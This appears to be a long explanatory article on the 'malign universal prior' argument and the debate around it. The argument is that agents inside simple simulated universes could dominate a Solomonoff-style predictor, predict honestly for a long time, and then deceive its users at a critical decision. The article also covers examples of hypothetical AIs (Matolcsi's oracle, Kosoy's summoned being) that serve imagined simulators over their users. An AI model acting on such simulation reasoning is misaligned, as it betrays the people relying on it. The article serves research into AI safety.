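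Their "dogmatic prior" can keep an agent following any computable policy, such as always sitting still. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. The prior gives a weight of 0.5 to a world that behaves normally while the agent sits still but never gives any reward again once it moves, and a weight of 0.005 to an ordinary universal mixture of worlds. The two make the same predictions for as long as the agent sits still, so the evidence never changes the ratio between them, and the agent stays 99 per cent sure that moving would end its rewards forever. Its expected reward from moving is therefore at most about 0.0099, so it keeps sitting still as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

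Another prior makes the agent indifferent to everything it could do in a fixed lifetime. It comes from a computer that scrambles the agent's actions with random digits before they can affect anything, so every action has the same expected reward.

The punishing world is a fixed rule, and no agent inside either prior intends the result. The problem comes from an unlucky or hostile choice of computer. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on such a choice, and it applies even to a predictor that takes no actions. In both problems, the harmful hypothesis fits all the evidence until it is too late.

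### Simulations that sway an AI

The idea that someone far away could manipulate an AI's beliefs is older than the malign prior argument. A commenter on Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* credits it to Rolf Nelson, who posted it to the SL4 mailing list in 2007 and then developed it on a blog. Nelson considered how a friendly AI might influence an unfriendly one. If the friendly AI simulated the unfriendly one many times, the unfriendly AI would have to consider that it was probably in a simulation whose creators would decide what happened to it next.

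Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, considered using simplicity to define a particular human mathematically, as the shortest program that reproduces what the person does. If the universe has a short description, the shortest program may describe the whole universe and give no information specific to the person. It may also rely on a more powerful agent that simulates the person, and that agent could control the answers by changing the person's surroundings.

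Arbital's page describes the attack on an AI that tries to do what its programmers want. A distant superintelligence runs a million copies of this AI, all with the same experiences. If the AI simply counts copies, it concludes that it is almost certainly one of the simulated ones, and that its "programmers" are whatever the superintelligence made them. The AI goes wrong by working out what the superintelligence would do, without any signal passing between them.

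A companion page, Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, describes another danger, closer to a daemon. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail has a hostile superintelligence running inside it. The page recommends building the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all.

Someone had named the problem after Christiano, who asked for the name to be dropped and commented that many people had seen the issue earlier, probably including Wei Dai. Christiano also pointed out in that discussion that an AI with a universal prior doesn't count copies. The programs corresponding to "I am not in a simulation" have some fixed length, and a superintelligence can't make them longer by running another million copies. For such a predictor, the worry has to be restated in terms of program length in bits.

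### How the agents get in

A program's weight doesn't depend on how long it runs. A program that applies some laws of physics to a simple starting state for an extremely long time may be only a few dozen bits long. Christiano guessed that Turing machines, a simple formal model of a computer, could run universes rich enough for life with as few as two to four internal states. In some of these universes, life would arise, spread and come to control most of what existed. These creatures add nothing to the program's length because they follow from the physics.

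The shortest way to predict something in our world might be to go through another, simple universe, if that takes less description than writing the prediction out directly. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) offers an analogy with a made-up programming language that is identical to Python, except that every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. A program that prints "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Python also has a command, exec, that runs whatever program follows it in quotation marks. Typing that command the long way and putting the ordinary Python program in quotation marks takes 66 characters, and the saving grows with longer programs. Nearly all the shortest programs in this language are therefore really ordinary Python programs, and they would bypass any safety feature the designers had built in that Python lacks.

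The inhabitants eventually do physics and discover that their laws are very short in some formal language. From this they can infer that they live inside a short program, and that anyone who uses a prior based on that language gives weight to what they do. In a 2016 passage quoted in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano wrote that they would begin by "getting our foot in the door". They would look across the universes they care about for places where someone uses such a prior to make an important decision, preferably a version that gives their own universe a lot of weight.

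The agents also need a way to affect the program's output. A program that simulates a universe prints nothing useful unless it has a rule for turning part of that universe into a string. Xu's example for our universe is a program that, starting in 2100, prints a digit every hour, 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move the iron could choose the output. That rule takes a lot of bits to state, so the agents would concentrate on simpler ones.

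Agents inside a program can't see which rule it uses to produce its output, but they can list the possible rules, rank them by length, and control what many of them read. Christiano later suggested that they might write their message in star-sized clumps of matter, or use physics experiments that reach energies never seen before. They would never find out whether this worked. If a rule reads from something they don't control, its output won't match anyone's data and the program drops out, so the argument depends only on the programs whose rules they guessed correctly.

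Next the agents choose a target and simulate its universe to work out what the sensor there will record, which they send out digit by digit. Their program matches the data as well as one that always sends the correct digits, so it keeps its full weight. When the important decision comes, they send different digits.

Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which the agents need only one false prediction to succeed. People lock someone in a room to think for a year, ask the predictor what that person will say at the end, and act on the prediction immediately. If the agents have supplied a manipulative message, the true answer arrives a year late. The agents' program then loses all its weight, but they already have what they wanted. In Xu's example, the decision is which program to write and run next, and the agents supply a program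 that contains them.

The plan to behave and then deviate comes from the agents' own reasoning, so it doesn't have to be written into their program. By contrast, the program that printed 010101 for a thousand digits and then switched to zeros needed 12 extra bits to specify when to switch. Christiano expected some civilizations to go on predicting honestly forever, but he thought most would have some purpose of their own.

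Nobody has to run any of these programs. Christiano had in mind AI systems that reason about what the universal prior would predict, since no system can compute the prior itself. One of several disputed points is whether agents in a program that nobody runs would have any reason to act.

### Two bit budgets

The agents have to compete with the honest hypothesis, a program that simulates our universe and reads off what our camera records. The program's length is roughly the combined length of the laws of physics, the starting conditions, and a pointer that picks out the camera. The laws could be quite short, but the pointer can't be, because it has to find one device on one planet in a vast universe. Christiano noted that the data might be a pattern of magnetization on a piece of a hard drive that is moving through space.

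| | Honest hypothesis | Hypothesis with agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universe | Our laws and starting conditions | Another universe's laws and starting conditions |
| Reading rule | A pointer to our camera | A pointer to a channel that the agents control |
| Motive | None needed | The chance that the agents try this at all |
| Our data | Follow from the pointer | The chance that the agents choose our camera to copy |

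Xu tried to estimate the first two parts of the agents' description length with Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The shortest known programs for it take from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and a friend told Xu that the 6-byte version holds only about 4 bytes of information. Xu added 8 bytes for a starting pattern that fits in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps", then rounded the total of 14 bytes up to 16, or 128 bits. Nobody has shown that a pattern this small would lead to intelligent life.

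The motive to steer the prior may add only a few bits to a program's length. A program can take random digits from its own later bits, so a civilization that makes some choice by chance corresponds to a family of programs. If the civilization tries to steer the prior with a probability of 1 per cent, programs with 1 per cent of the family's total weight do so. This is equivalent to adding log₂ 100, or about 7 bits, to the program's length, and the civilizations in the other 99 per cent can spend their resources on something else.

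Christiano illustrated why agents could steer the prior even if they were unlikely to try. If their programs would outweigh the honest one by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9 per cent of the total weight. If they try half the time, the ratio falls to 500 to 1, and they still have 99.8 per cent. If they try one time in a hundred, the ratio is 10 to 1, and they have 91 per cent.

Choosing our camera seems to take far more bits. A 16-byte program can't contain the details of what a camera on Earth records. But the agents can find those details by drawing programs at random from the same prior that the predictor uses, running them, and copying the output of one. Their chance of drawing the honest program for our camera would equal its weight in the prior. If they did nothing else, the honest program would easily outweigh theirs, because theirs would be penalized for the full length of the honest program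 as well as the bits that specify their own universe.

### The anthropic update

The agents can do better by discarding most of the strings they draw. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) points out that a universal prior also covers observations from inside a star or a random cloud of dust. No decisions depend on those, so the agents can ignore them and keep only the strings that someone is feeding to a predictor for an important decision.

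Christiano supposed, for illustration, that one string in a quadrillion might be worth influencing. When the agents draw only from those strings, each one becomes a quadrillion times more likely. This gives them an advantage of log₂ 10¹⁵, or about 50 bits, over drawing from the whole prior.

People call this step the anthropic update. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one is able to observe anything at all. Here, the agents condition on the fact that their output matters only if it reaches a predictor that uses a particular prior to decide something important. Taylor notes that Solomonoff induction can't make this update on its own. According to Wyeth, this is because it doesn't treat itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It would assign low probability to being inside a robot, whereas the agents assume that a predictor receives their output.

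The length of the honest program now cancels out, because the agents' total includes it too, minus the bits they save by ignoring strings that don't matter. The comparison is then between those saved bits and the bits it takes to describe the agents, their channel and their motive.

In 2016 Christiano thought it plausible that the consequentialists' share of the prior, excluding trivial programs, was more than one in a million or one in a billion. That corresponds to a penalty of 20 to 30 bits. Using 30 bits, plus 7 for a civilization that tries only 1 per cent of the time, the total penalty is 37 bits. The agents' advantage is 50 bits, so they come out 13 bits ahead. They therefore outweigh the honest program by 2¹³, or 8,192, to 1, which leaves it about 0.01 per cent of the weight.

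Using Xu's figure of 128 bits for the universe and its channel reverses the result. The agents then need 135 bits and save 50, so the honest program has an 85-bit advantage and the agents have almost no influence. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and a difference of a few dozen bits either way is enough to decide the result.

Other estimates of the saving differ a good deal. The agents can also favour predictors whose reference computer makes the agents' own universe short to describe. Xu guessed that this makes them between a million and a billion times more effective in the cases that matter, which is worth 20 to 30 bits, and that concentrating on important decisions adds a factor of 1,000, or 10 bits. But Xu also argued that anyone who used the prior for an important decision would already have given it at least a megabyte of observations, so that only programs of about a million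 bytes would survive, leaving plenty of room for a civilization. This seems wrong to me as it stands, since a very short program can print a very long string. The argument would work only if the observations were still long after the best possible compression.

Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion by a different route, in a passage that Wyeth quotes. Suppose that the agents' universe has the same laws as ours but different starting conditions, and that they fill it with physical replicas of our planet, controlled by hidden machines. Pointing to one replica takes about as many bits as pointing to the real planet. So each replica has about the same weight as the original, and a trillion of them together gain another log₂ 10¹², or about 40 bits. This gain is limited, because all the replicas together can't weigh more than the programs that simulate their universe.

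Christiano also argued that the agents' weight would tend to grow. The agents try to copy the mix of data strings that arrive wherever anyone uses this prior for an important decision. Averaged over all of those places, no method can predict better than one that copies the mix exactly. So on average, more data should increase the weight of the agents' programs as long as the agents predict honestly, though that weight could still fall in a particular place.

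An honest program could in principle make the anthropic update too. It might find the strings that someone is using this prior to predict and print one of them, without simulating a civilization or ending in a deliberately false prediction. Christiano thought that such a program would have to be extremely short to compete, and that stating the prior inside one of its own programs would typically take many more bits than specifying a simple universe with life in it. Critics answer that the agents would also have to describe the prior in some way.

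## Does the malign prior argument hold up?

Most of the dispute over Christiano's argument has taken place in blog posts and their comments. LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts dated between June 2018 and April 2025. Many disagreements are about quantities that nobody can measure, such as how many bits it takes to describe a civilization. A few objections would defeat the argument whatever those quantities were.

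### The price of a schemer

Vladimir Mikulik, who later co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the word "mesa-optimizer", restated the argument in July 2018, after being confused by Christiano's version for a long time. The restatement has one premise and one conclusion:

- Premise: for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to output the string is shorter than the string's intended generator.
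- Conclusion: most of the prior probability of those strings comes from programs with reasoners in them.

The intended generator of a camera's footage is the honest program. The prior depends only on a program's length in bits, not on how natural people find it as the source of the footage. Mikulik doubted that the premise holds for most strings. The best candidates for it are strings of false footage, which match the real footage up to some moment and then depart from it. A program that produces such a string directly has to contain the intended generator and a description of when and how to depart, which leaves more room for a reasoner to be the shorter program.

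A commenter on Mikulik's post objected that the program for a schemer who wants to fool people about our camera should always be longer than the honest program, because it needs all the same information plus the ability to scheme. Christiano replied that neither the scheming nor our camera has to be written into the program, because the schemers evolve by themselves and can pick a target at random from the strings worth influencing.

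The commenter then argued that if predicting some string is so useful, there must be a simple reason why, and that this reason should give a short way to compute the string without any agents. Christiano disagreed. He replied that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other spots on Earth but no simpler to describe, and that a program without agents would need its own definition of "important". He agreed that the whole question was how to pick out important strings most simply.

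Someone else in the discussion pointed out that some programs would contain reasoners who want us to believe the truth and so promote the correct continuation. This would help only partly, because the prior's forecasts would then depend on which reasoners had the most weight and would no longer be much evidence about our own universe.

X4vier, a LessWrong writer, had raised another objection in June 2018. The agents would have to simulate all sorts of universes to find the important decisions, only to gain a small influence shared with rivals who wanted something else. They might prefer to spend the computing on things they enjoy. Christiano replied that competition doesn't weaken the argument. If few civilizations try to steer the prior, each one that tries gets a lot of influence, and if so many try that each gets very little, agents already control most of the prior. Xu suggested that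 rivals could avoid cancelling each other out if, for example, 100 equally matched civilizations each acted with a probability of 1 per cent, so that usually only one or two of them would be trying to steer the prior.

Christiano conceded that the agents may not be able to run a precise simulation of everything that has happened on Earth. If good predictions of our camera require one, the true universal prior might turn out to be benign once it has enough real data. This would give little protection to an AI that only reasons about the prior, since it couldn't tell a precise simulation of history from a rough one.

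### An output that nobody inside can see

In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, argued that agents inside a program have no way to learn how to control what it prints. Cohen described the program as a Turing machine with several work tapes for its calculations and a separate output tape that it can write to but never read. The agents live on the work tapes. Nothing the machine prints affects them, so they can't learn anything about the output by experiment. For every machine that prints a 1 in a given situation, an otherwise identical machine prints a 0, and the two have equal weight.

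Suppose the agents know everything about their machine except its 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "write nothing". There are 3⁸⁰ possible combinations, so specifying the right one takes about 127 bits. However intelligent the agents are, they can't guess it at better than chance.

Cohen also thought that sensible agents wouldn't behave as Christiano's story requires. Imagine one slot machine that always pays 0.9 and another that pays either 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensible player takes the 0.9 rather than tossing a coin to guess what the second machine will pay and acting as if the guess were right. But Christiano's civilizations make a wild guess about their output, act on it, and devote themselves to a project they care about only slightly. Christiano counted a few extra bits for each oddity. By the end, Cohen thought, the argument relied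 almost entirely on those bits and hardly at all on the agents' ability to reason about consequences.

Christiano replied that the honest program has the same difficulty. Its rule, which reads magnetized spots on one particular hard drive, is also a tiny fraction of all possible rules. The agents only need to put their digits where a larger fraction of rules will read them, and they can cover many rules at once by sending the same digits in many physical forms.

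Guessing a rule backwards also loses the agents only half of their weight, or one bit. Suppose the real data so far are 010011 and the agents want the predictor to expect a 1 next. They send 0100111 as a series of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the rule reads the frequencies the other way round, the program prints 1011000, which is wrong from the first digit, so the program drops out immediately. It can't print the correct data and then end with the opposite of what the agents wanted.

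They disagreed about timing as well. Cohen expected most simple machines to start printing long before life evolved, which would leave the agents nothing to control. Cohen also thought that agents who believed someone was running their machine and would stop it after a mistake would see a deliberate false prediction as suicide. Christiano pointed out that the honest program also has to wait, because for most of the universe's history there was no camera. And nobody is running the machine, so nobody can switch it off. A comment on Mikulik's post suggests that a short program could wait by watching one location and printing only once a pattern appears there that would almost never arise naturally. A civilization could then think for as long as it liked before making the pattern.

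Christiano admitted that two things favour the camera. It exists earlier in history than the agents' messages, and less happens in its world, so a rule such as "find something interesting and read from there" is more likely to find it. He thought both effects were tiny compared with the advantage the agents get from trying to be found.

Cohen eventually proposed a cleaner comparison. The agents have to find our camera among all the important strings, and so does a program that lists the important strings directly, without simulating anybody. That cost is the same on both sides. What remains is the cost of getting agents to produce the list and the cost of producing it directly, for which Cohen gave these rough guesses:

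| Program with agents | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Agents evolve | 18 |
| Their machine has printed nothing yet | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control its output | 40 |
| They decide to copy the important strings | 15 |
| They plan a false prediction | 5 |
| **Total** | **96** |
| **Direct program** | **30** |

With a lead of 66 bits, the direct program would outweigh the agents by about 70 billion billion to 1. But Cohen gave wide ranges for the guesses, from 18 to 150 bits for controlling the output and from 18 to 100 for the direct program.

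Christiano thought some of the figures were unfair to the agents. The last two steps account for 20 bits, which amounts to assuming that only one civilization in a million would attempt this. Christiano found that surprisingly low, though not totally indefensible. The figures for the first three steps also assume that the agents have to discover how their machine works. But if a short program can search many worlds for important predictors, an equally short one can search them for messages that somebody left on purpose. The agents can choose the kind of message that is easiest to find, so searching for messages ought to be simpler.

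Cohen accepted that this would save the agents a lot, though a program that finds several conflicting messages would still need a rule for choosing between them. Cohen's very preliminary guess was that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other, a large concession from the earlier gap of 66. The biggest remaining question was then the civilizations' motives, and neither Cohen nor Christiano had a way to estimate how many civilizations would want to do this.

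### Computable agents and an uncomputable prior

No program can calculate the universal prior, so no program can simulate someone who calculates it. In the 2024 post mentioned above, the blogger nostalgebraist asked what the agents are then looking for when they search other universes. They could look for people who use some computable procedure that resembles the prior. But Christiano's conclusion is about the prior itself, and nostalgebraist hadn't seen anyone explain how studying such a procedure would show the agents how to influence the prior.

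Speed makes this worse. Suppose the agents find someone whose procedure runs many programs, including the agents' own. To see what will happen, the agents have to simulate that person, whose predictor simulates the agents, who simulate the person, and so on. Each level also includes stars and galaxies irrelevant to the prediction. If the first copy of the agents runs a thousand times slower than they do, they will have to wait ten billion years to see what it does in its ten-millionth year. By the time they learn which message the person reads, it will be far too late to send it.

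People also want predictors that answer in a reasonable time, and these favour fast programs. A program that simulates a universe until a civilization appears is extremely slow. So the agents have weight in the universal prior, which they can't calculate, but almost none in the practical predictors they could study.

One commenter answered that theorists routinely study an ideal case first and correct for the differences later. Computer scientists, for instance, analyse an algorithm's worst case, which usually gives a good idea of how fast it will be in practice. The commenter also thought that the agents could do without the nested simulations. One of ten experts advising a government can work out what will impress the ministers, and how to make the other nine look less reliable, without building a copy of the government. Good predictors also don't always favour speed, since physicists accept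 theories whose consequences take enormous computation to work out.

nostalgebraist replied that some idealizations fail badly even when the real case is very close to the ideal one. Air has very little internal friction, but that little creates a thin layer of slowed air next to an aeroplane's wing, and engineers who left it out would get large effects wrong. The agents' approximation of the prior has to include people with a coarser approximation, whose hypotheses include people with a coarser one still. Nobody knows whether the errors settle down or build up from level to level. The commenter pointed to chess programs, some of which look a few moves ahead and then pretend that both players will move at random. That is a terrible model of the opponent, yet the programs play well. The commenter offered this only as a reason to start by assuming that the ideal case is informative.

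Logicians have a partial remedy for predictions that refer to themselves, called a reflective oracle. It is an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle gives odds instead. For example, suppose a predictor announces which of two doors you will choose, and you always choose the other one. No definite announcement can be right, but "50 per cent each" can be, if you toss a coin when you hear it.

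Some commenters doubted that agents could send a message through such a device. One expected the message to be random noise, since the agents' actions depend on the answer they get, and the answer depends on their actions. The reply was that noise results only when the agents work against the prediction, as in the doors case. If they have 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions, and there are only two they would still choose after the oracle predicted them, the oracle's answer narrows the possibilities by 99 bits. Both sides wanted a formal model, but neither had one.

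In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have since worked out part of what such a model would need, while studying cooperation between agents that predict one another. Their agents start from a version of the Solomonoff prior in which each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent itself and any other agents of the same kind. They prove that, with a reflective oracle, these agents can form consistent predictions about each other. An agent's predictions also converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses.

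This result is good evidence that a universal prior can have its own users inside its hypotheses without contradiction. But no computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, so the result doesn't show that the same holds for a working machine. Convergence is also a long-run guarantee, and like Solomonoff's limit on the number of errors, it can hold even if agents mislead the user once, at the worst possible time.

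nostalgebraist had another objection, about motives. If the manipulators and their victims all live in computable universes and all reason about the same prior, each civilization could be on either side. A civilization that expects the others to reason as it does would see that deciding to manipulate amounts to deciding to be manipulated, and everyone would be better off if nobody did it. A commenter thought that the victims would be different because they would be naive. They would build a machine that works out which universe it is most likely to be in and acts on the answer, without asking who might have arranged it. If there are few such machines, the agents have no reason to bother. nostalgebraist basically agreed with this version, which makes the danger depend on how many civilizations build machines that careless.

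### Should we believe the simulation too?

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument for a simpler reason. If the universal prior is a good way to reason and gives a lot of weight to the possibility that somebody is simulating us, then perhaps we should too. A predictor that alerted us to the simulators would be working correctly.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains that Wyeth gave up this view because of the anthropic update, after conversations at a conference, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat. People who build a predictor know from the start that its data come from a predictor's sensor. A Solomonoff predictor doesn't start with this knowledge, so it assigns its situation a very low probability and gives credit to agents who offer an explanation. Its users would not give those agents credit, because the situation never surprised them.

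Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made a similar point with a story in a review of Xu's post. An immensely intelligent being wakes up with no memories. Seven wizards have summoned it to save their world, and it wants to help. But it keeps wondering why it is itself, and not one of the wizards or a milkmaid in a nearby village. It works out that many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate exactly this scene from its point of view. The hypothesis that it is in such a simulation perfectly explains why it finds itself at the centre of the wizards' world, though it explains very little about how that world works. The being concludes that the simulators really summoned it, and sets out to do what they want.

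Kosoy used the story to argue that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. A powerful AI would face the same problem if it preferred simple explanations, judged hypotheses only by how well they accounted for its own inputs, and could reason about what other civilizations would do. A milkmaid who reasoned the same way would reach a different conclusion, because few simulators would make that much effort over a milkmaid.

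Wei Dai's example of the replica planets shows what has to balance for the agents to win. In Wyeth's terms, someone uses the predictor in one universe, Predictoria, and the agents build the replicas in another, Adversaria, which has the same laws of physics, P. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | P) for its length when the laws are already available. The lengths of the two hypotheses are then roughly:

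Real planet: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start | P) + K(pointer to the planet)

Replica: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start | P) + K(pointer to the replica)

The first terms are identical. The second terms should be similar as long as the agents, their replicas and their hidden machines all arise from an ordinary starting state, because then nobody has to write them into the program. Dai thought the pointers would also be about equally long, so each replica would get about as much weight as the real planet.

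For this to work, civilizations like ours must be fairly likely to go on to build such replicas. Dai accepted that some would not, but thought the number of replicas would more than make up for them. Wyeth disputed that a trillion replicas count a trillion times as much as one. If telling them apart takes 40 more bits for each pointer, the extra length cancels the extra number almost exactly. Whether it takes that many bits depends on how the agents lay out the replicas.

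Each intervention also uses up a replica, since the replica's history no longer matches the user's. Dai replied that the agents could shut that replica down and use the resources for a new one that matched everything the user had seen so far, so their weight needn't shrink over time.

Wyeth replied that the hypothesis must also specify the moment of the intervention. Fewer than 2²⁰ moments, or about a million, can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so if the agents intervene only at moments that are easy to describe, the interventions must become rarer as history goes on. The user should eventually learn that this isn't that kind of simulation. But that could take a very long time, and the fear of an intervention might influence people for many years, especially around important decisions.

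Wyeth ended up comparing the bits needed to describe Adversaria's physics with the bits needed to point to our predictor among everything in our universe. The anthropic update gives the agents most of the second set of bits. Wyeth couldn't tell which quantity was larger and concluded only that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed".

Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life without having intelligence written into its laws, since a program that already contained a definition of intelligence could use it to point straight to our predictor. Life probably has to appear fairly early because, as Demski noticed, pointing to a very late time may take too many bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they need a lot of spare computing power. If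 several such universes exist, their inhabitants may also have to coordinate without being able to calculate the prior they are all trying to influence. Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, but its predictor must still be able to reason about Adversaria.

In the replies, one person suggested that an AI with a good decision theory could refuse to give in to threats from simulators. Another objected that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory. If the malign hypothesis has most of the weight, the agent will take it as a description of the world and won't see a simulator to refuse.

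### Does any of it matter in practice?

John Wentworth, another reviewer of Xu's post, doubted that agents could survive a long training run. In any world that a program can generate, a Solomonoff predictor with enough data does as well as the best program, so agents can no longer deceive it. Wentworth concluded that the agents are a danger only where this guarantee fails, as when the predictor's answers affect what happens next. Christiano replied that the agents could keep predicting well and deceive people only about important decisions for which no feedback arrives in time. Wentworth thought the central issue was whether people can tell which answer is right for every kind of question that an agent could recognize, rather than catastrophes. If people can tell, they can train the predictor on such questions beforehand.

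The same disagreement came up in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter recommended a computable predictor that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, and that has an error bound much like Solomonoff's. A critic replied that programs with hidden goals would also predict well on average, stay comfortably within the bound and choose when to make their few false predictions. The critic was willing to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound rules this out.

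In August 2022, Charlie Steiner tried to settle the matter with estimates. Someone who receives 10 million bits a second through the senses takes in about 10¹⁶ bits of experience over 80 years. The Earth contains about 10⁵¹ electrons, so describing its state would take far more bits than the experience itself. A non-malign program therefore can't start from a description of the Earth. Steiner concluded that the universal prior is malign but that this is not a big deal.

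Christiano accepted the argument but thought it unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He reasoned that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much cleverer than itself is using its computing power poorly, which its designers would want to fix anyway. Kosoy disagreed, because the predictor only has to reason about what the attackers would do, not run them, and that may take little computation. Christiano agreed that this was less wasteful, but still thought it a worse way to learn about the world than learning directly what the attackers had learned.

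The most accessible case for taking the problem seriously doesn't involve program lengths. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict honestly. Aliens demand territory from humanity, and people ask the oracle whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and if they give in. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and be glad it fought. But the oracle reasons that someone could easily simulate a great many oracles at moments like this one, so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that the simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values than humanity's. Such simulators would reward the advice to give in by showing the oracle a satisfied president, so it predicts that giving in will work out better.

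Matolcsi blames this partly on the difference between the oracle's position and everyone else's. A farmer whose planet the aliens take over can reasonably ask why anybody would simulate a farmer in such detail just to influence an oracle. But the larger mistake was asking for a probability without asking how much was at stake. Suppose the oracle is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and the right answer is worth 1 point there and a million points in the real world. Giving in has an expected value of about 1 point and fighting about 1,000, so fighting is much better even though the oracle is almost certain that giving in would please the president.

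This version avoids the disputes about output tapes and short universes, but it relies on an oracle that judges where it is by counting copies of itself, which a universal prior doesn't do. Matolcsi thinks the two versions are otherwise the same, and that probably neither matters in practice for now, because honest oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

How much this applies to trained AI systems depends on how they reason about their own situation. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post thought that an AI descended from language models would be able to dismiss hypotheses full of manipulators, as people can, and that only a system with a crude, hand-built module for working out where it is would be fooled. Another researcher told Kosoy that no theory about distant civilizations would persuade them to stab a member of their family. Kosoy answered that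 a good enough theory might, for example one that explained the exact values of physical constants when nothing else could, and that people already cut each other open with scalpels because they believe it will help.

### What each side would have to show

| In dispute | If the prior is malign | If it is benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program length | Agents and their motive take no more bits than a program that lists important predictions directly | The direct program is at least 10 bits shorter, which would leave the agents under a thousandth of the weight |
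| Reading the output | The rules that agents can serve outweigh those that read a camera | Agents appear too late, in too crowded a universe, to serve many simple rules |
| Approximation | A formal model in which agents with limited computing power steer a limited predictor | Errors build up at each level, or useful predictors give slow programs almost no weight |
| Belief in simulators | The predictor finds them likely only because it ignores what its users know | The users should find them just as likely |
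| Practice | A trained system would judge where it is from its inputs alone and act on the answer | Trained systems have other evidence or aims that outweigh such reasoning |

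## Can a predictor be built that such agents cannot exploit?

Someone who plans to rely on a predictor can look for one that would be safe whichever side is right about the malign prior. MIRI called this problem benign induction. Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a series of repairs, each of which runs into a new attack.

The test case is again the person who thinks for a year in a sealed room. The predictor has read a string of digits, x, from a sensor, and has to predict now what the person will say.

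### A predictor that knows it is in the world

In Christiano's argument, the agents get much of their weight from the anthropic update, which a Solomonoff predictor can't make. Taylor therefore considers a predictor that can. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates an ordinary predictor with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can hold every game it might be in his head, in full, and is unsure only which one he is playing. Since he isn't in the game, he never has to think about himself.

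A "naturalized" predictor would treat itself as an object in the world. It would try to work out where in the universe predictors like itself have received x, and what they receive next, rather than which program prints x.

Suppose aliens build a trillion such predictors and feed each one a guess at x followed by a message of their own. If one guess in a billion is right, a thousand of these predictors have received the same data as ours. Ours has no way to distinguish itself from them, so it gives the aliens' message a probability of 99.9 per cent. The number of copies matters only because of the repair, since extra copies have no effect on a universal prior.

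Guessing x could be very hard. If the sensor data include 100 bits of noise, the aliens need about 10³⁰ tries for each match. But that protects us only if there is a single natural Earth. If the universe is big enough to hold many, the noise rules out the same fraction of natural Earths as of fake ones.

Taylor replies that even if the predictor learned to disregard simulations as unreal, the aliens could use real planets. There are many galaxies, so they could turn some into "zoos", planets much like those on which life evolves naturally, with nanobots to influence what the person in the room says. Dai's replica planets serve the same purpose against an ordinary Solomonoff predictor.

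What happens on a natural Earth has more influence on the rest of the universe than what happens in a zoo, so Taylor considers weighting each predictor by the influence of the decisions that depend on it. If one natural Earth counts for a million and each of a thousand zoos counts for 1, the natural Earth gets 99.9 per cent of the weight. But this requires specifying in advance which parts of the universe are important. If the measure is volume, for example, regardless of whether anyone could live there, the aliens can give every zoo a huge, worthless region of space that also counts for a million, and the natural Earth's share falls back to 0.1 per cent. Getting the measure right before doing any induction looked very hard to Taylor, and Christiano was also pessimistic about it.

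Kosoy commented that nobody needs to write such a measure by hand. An agent with the right goals will act as if it is on the Earth where its choices matter most, even if it thinks it is probably somewhere else. But its designers have to give it those goals. If it learns them by watching a human teacher, aliens who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can corrupt its goals too.

### Charging for computation

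Predicting one person in a room shouldn't require any reasoning about aliens. The speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, might let a predictor avoid it. This prior penalizes a program for running time as well as for length. Roughly, a program of L bits that runs for t steps gets a weight of 2^(−L)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit of length.

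If simulating the person takes 10²⁰ steps and simulating a universe with aliens and zoos takes 10⁶⁰, the second program's penalty for running time is larger by log₂ 10⁴⁰, or about 133 bits. In Christiano's illustration, the agents gained only about 50 bits from the anthropic update, so the penalty would more than cancel that gain.

Taylor still doubted that it would work, because a program can take the aliens into account without simulating them, by reasoning abstractly about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo. Such a program could be both short and fast. One commenter did not see how, since to print the right digits the program would surely have to determine what the aliens had decided to send, and that seemed to require simulating them. Nobody answered the commenter. Much depends on whether another clever reasoner could arrive at the aliens' message with little computation, and the aliens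 would have every reason to choose such a message.

Taylor got more encouragement from Christiano's remark about neural networks without weight sharing, which use each adjustable number only once. Image-recognition networks usually do share weights, since they apply the same small filter at every point of a picture. A large enough network that shares weights this way could run Conway's Game of Life, where every cell follows the same rule, and Taylor thought it would have the same problem as Solomonoff induction.

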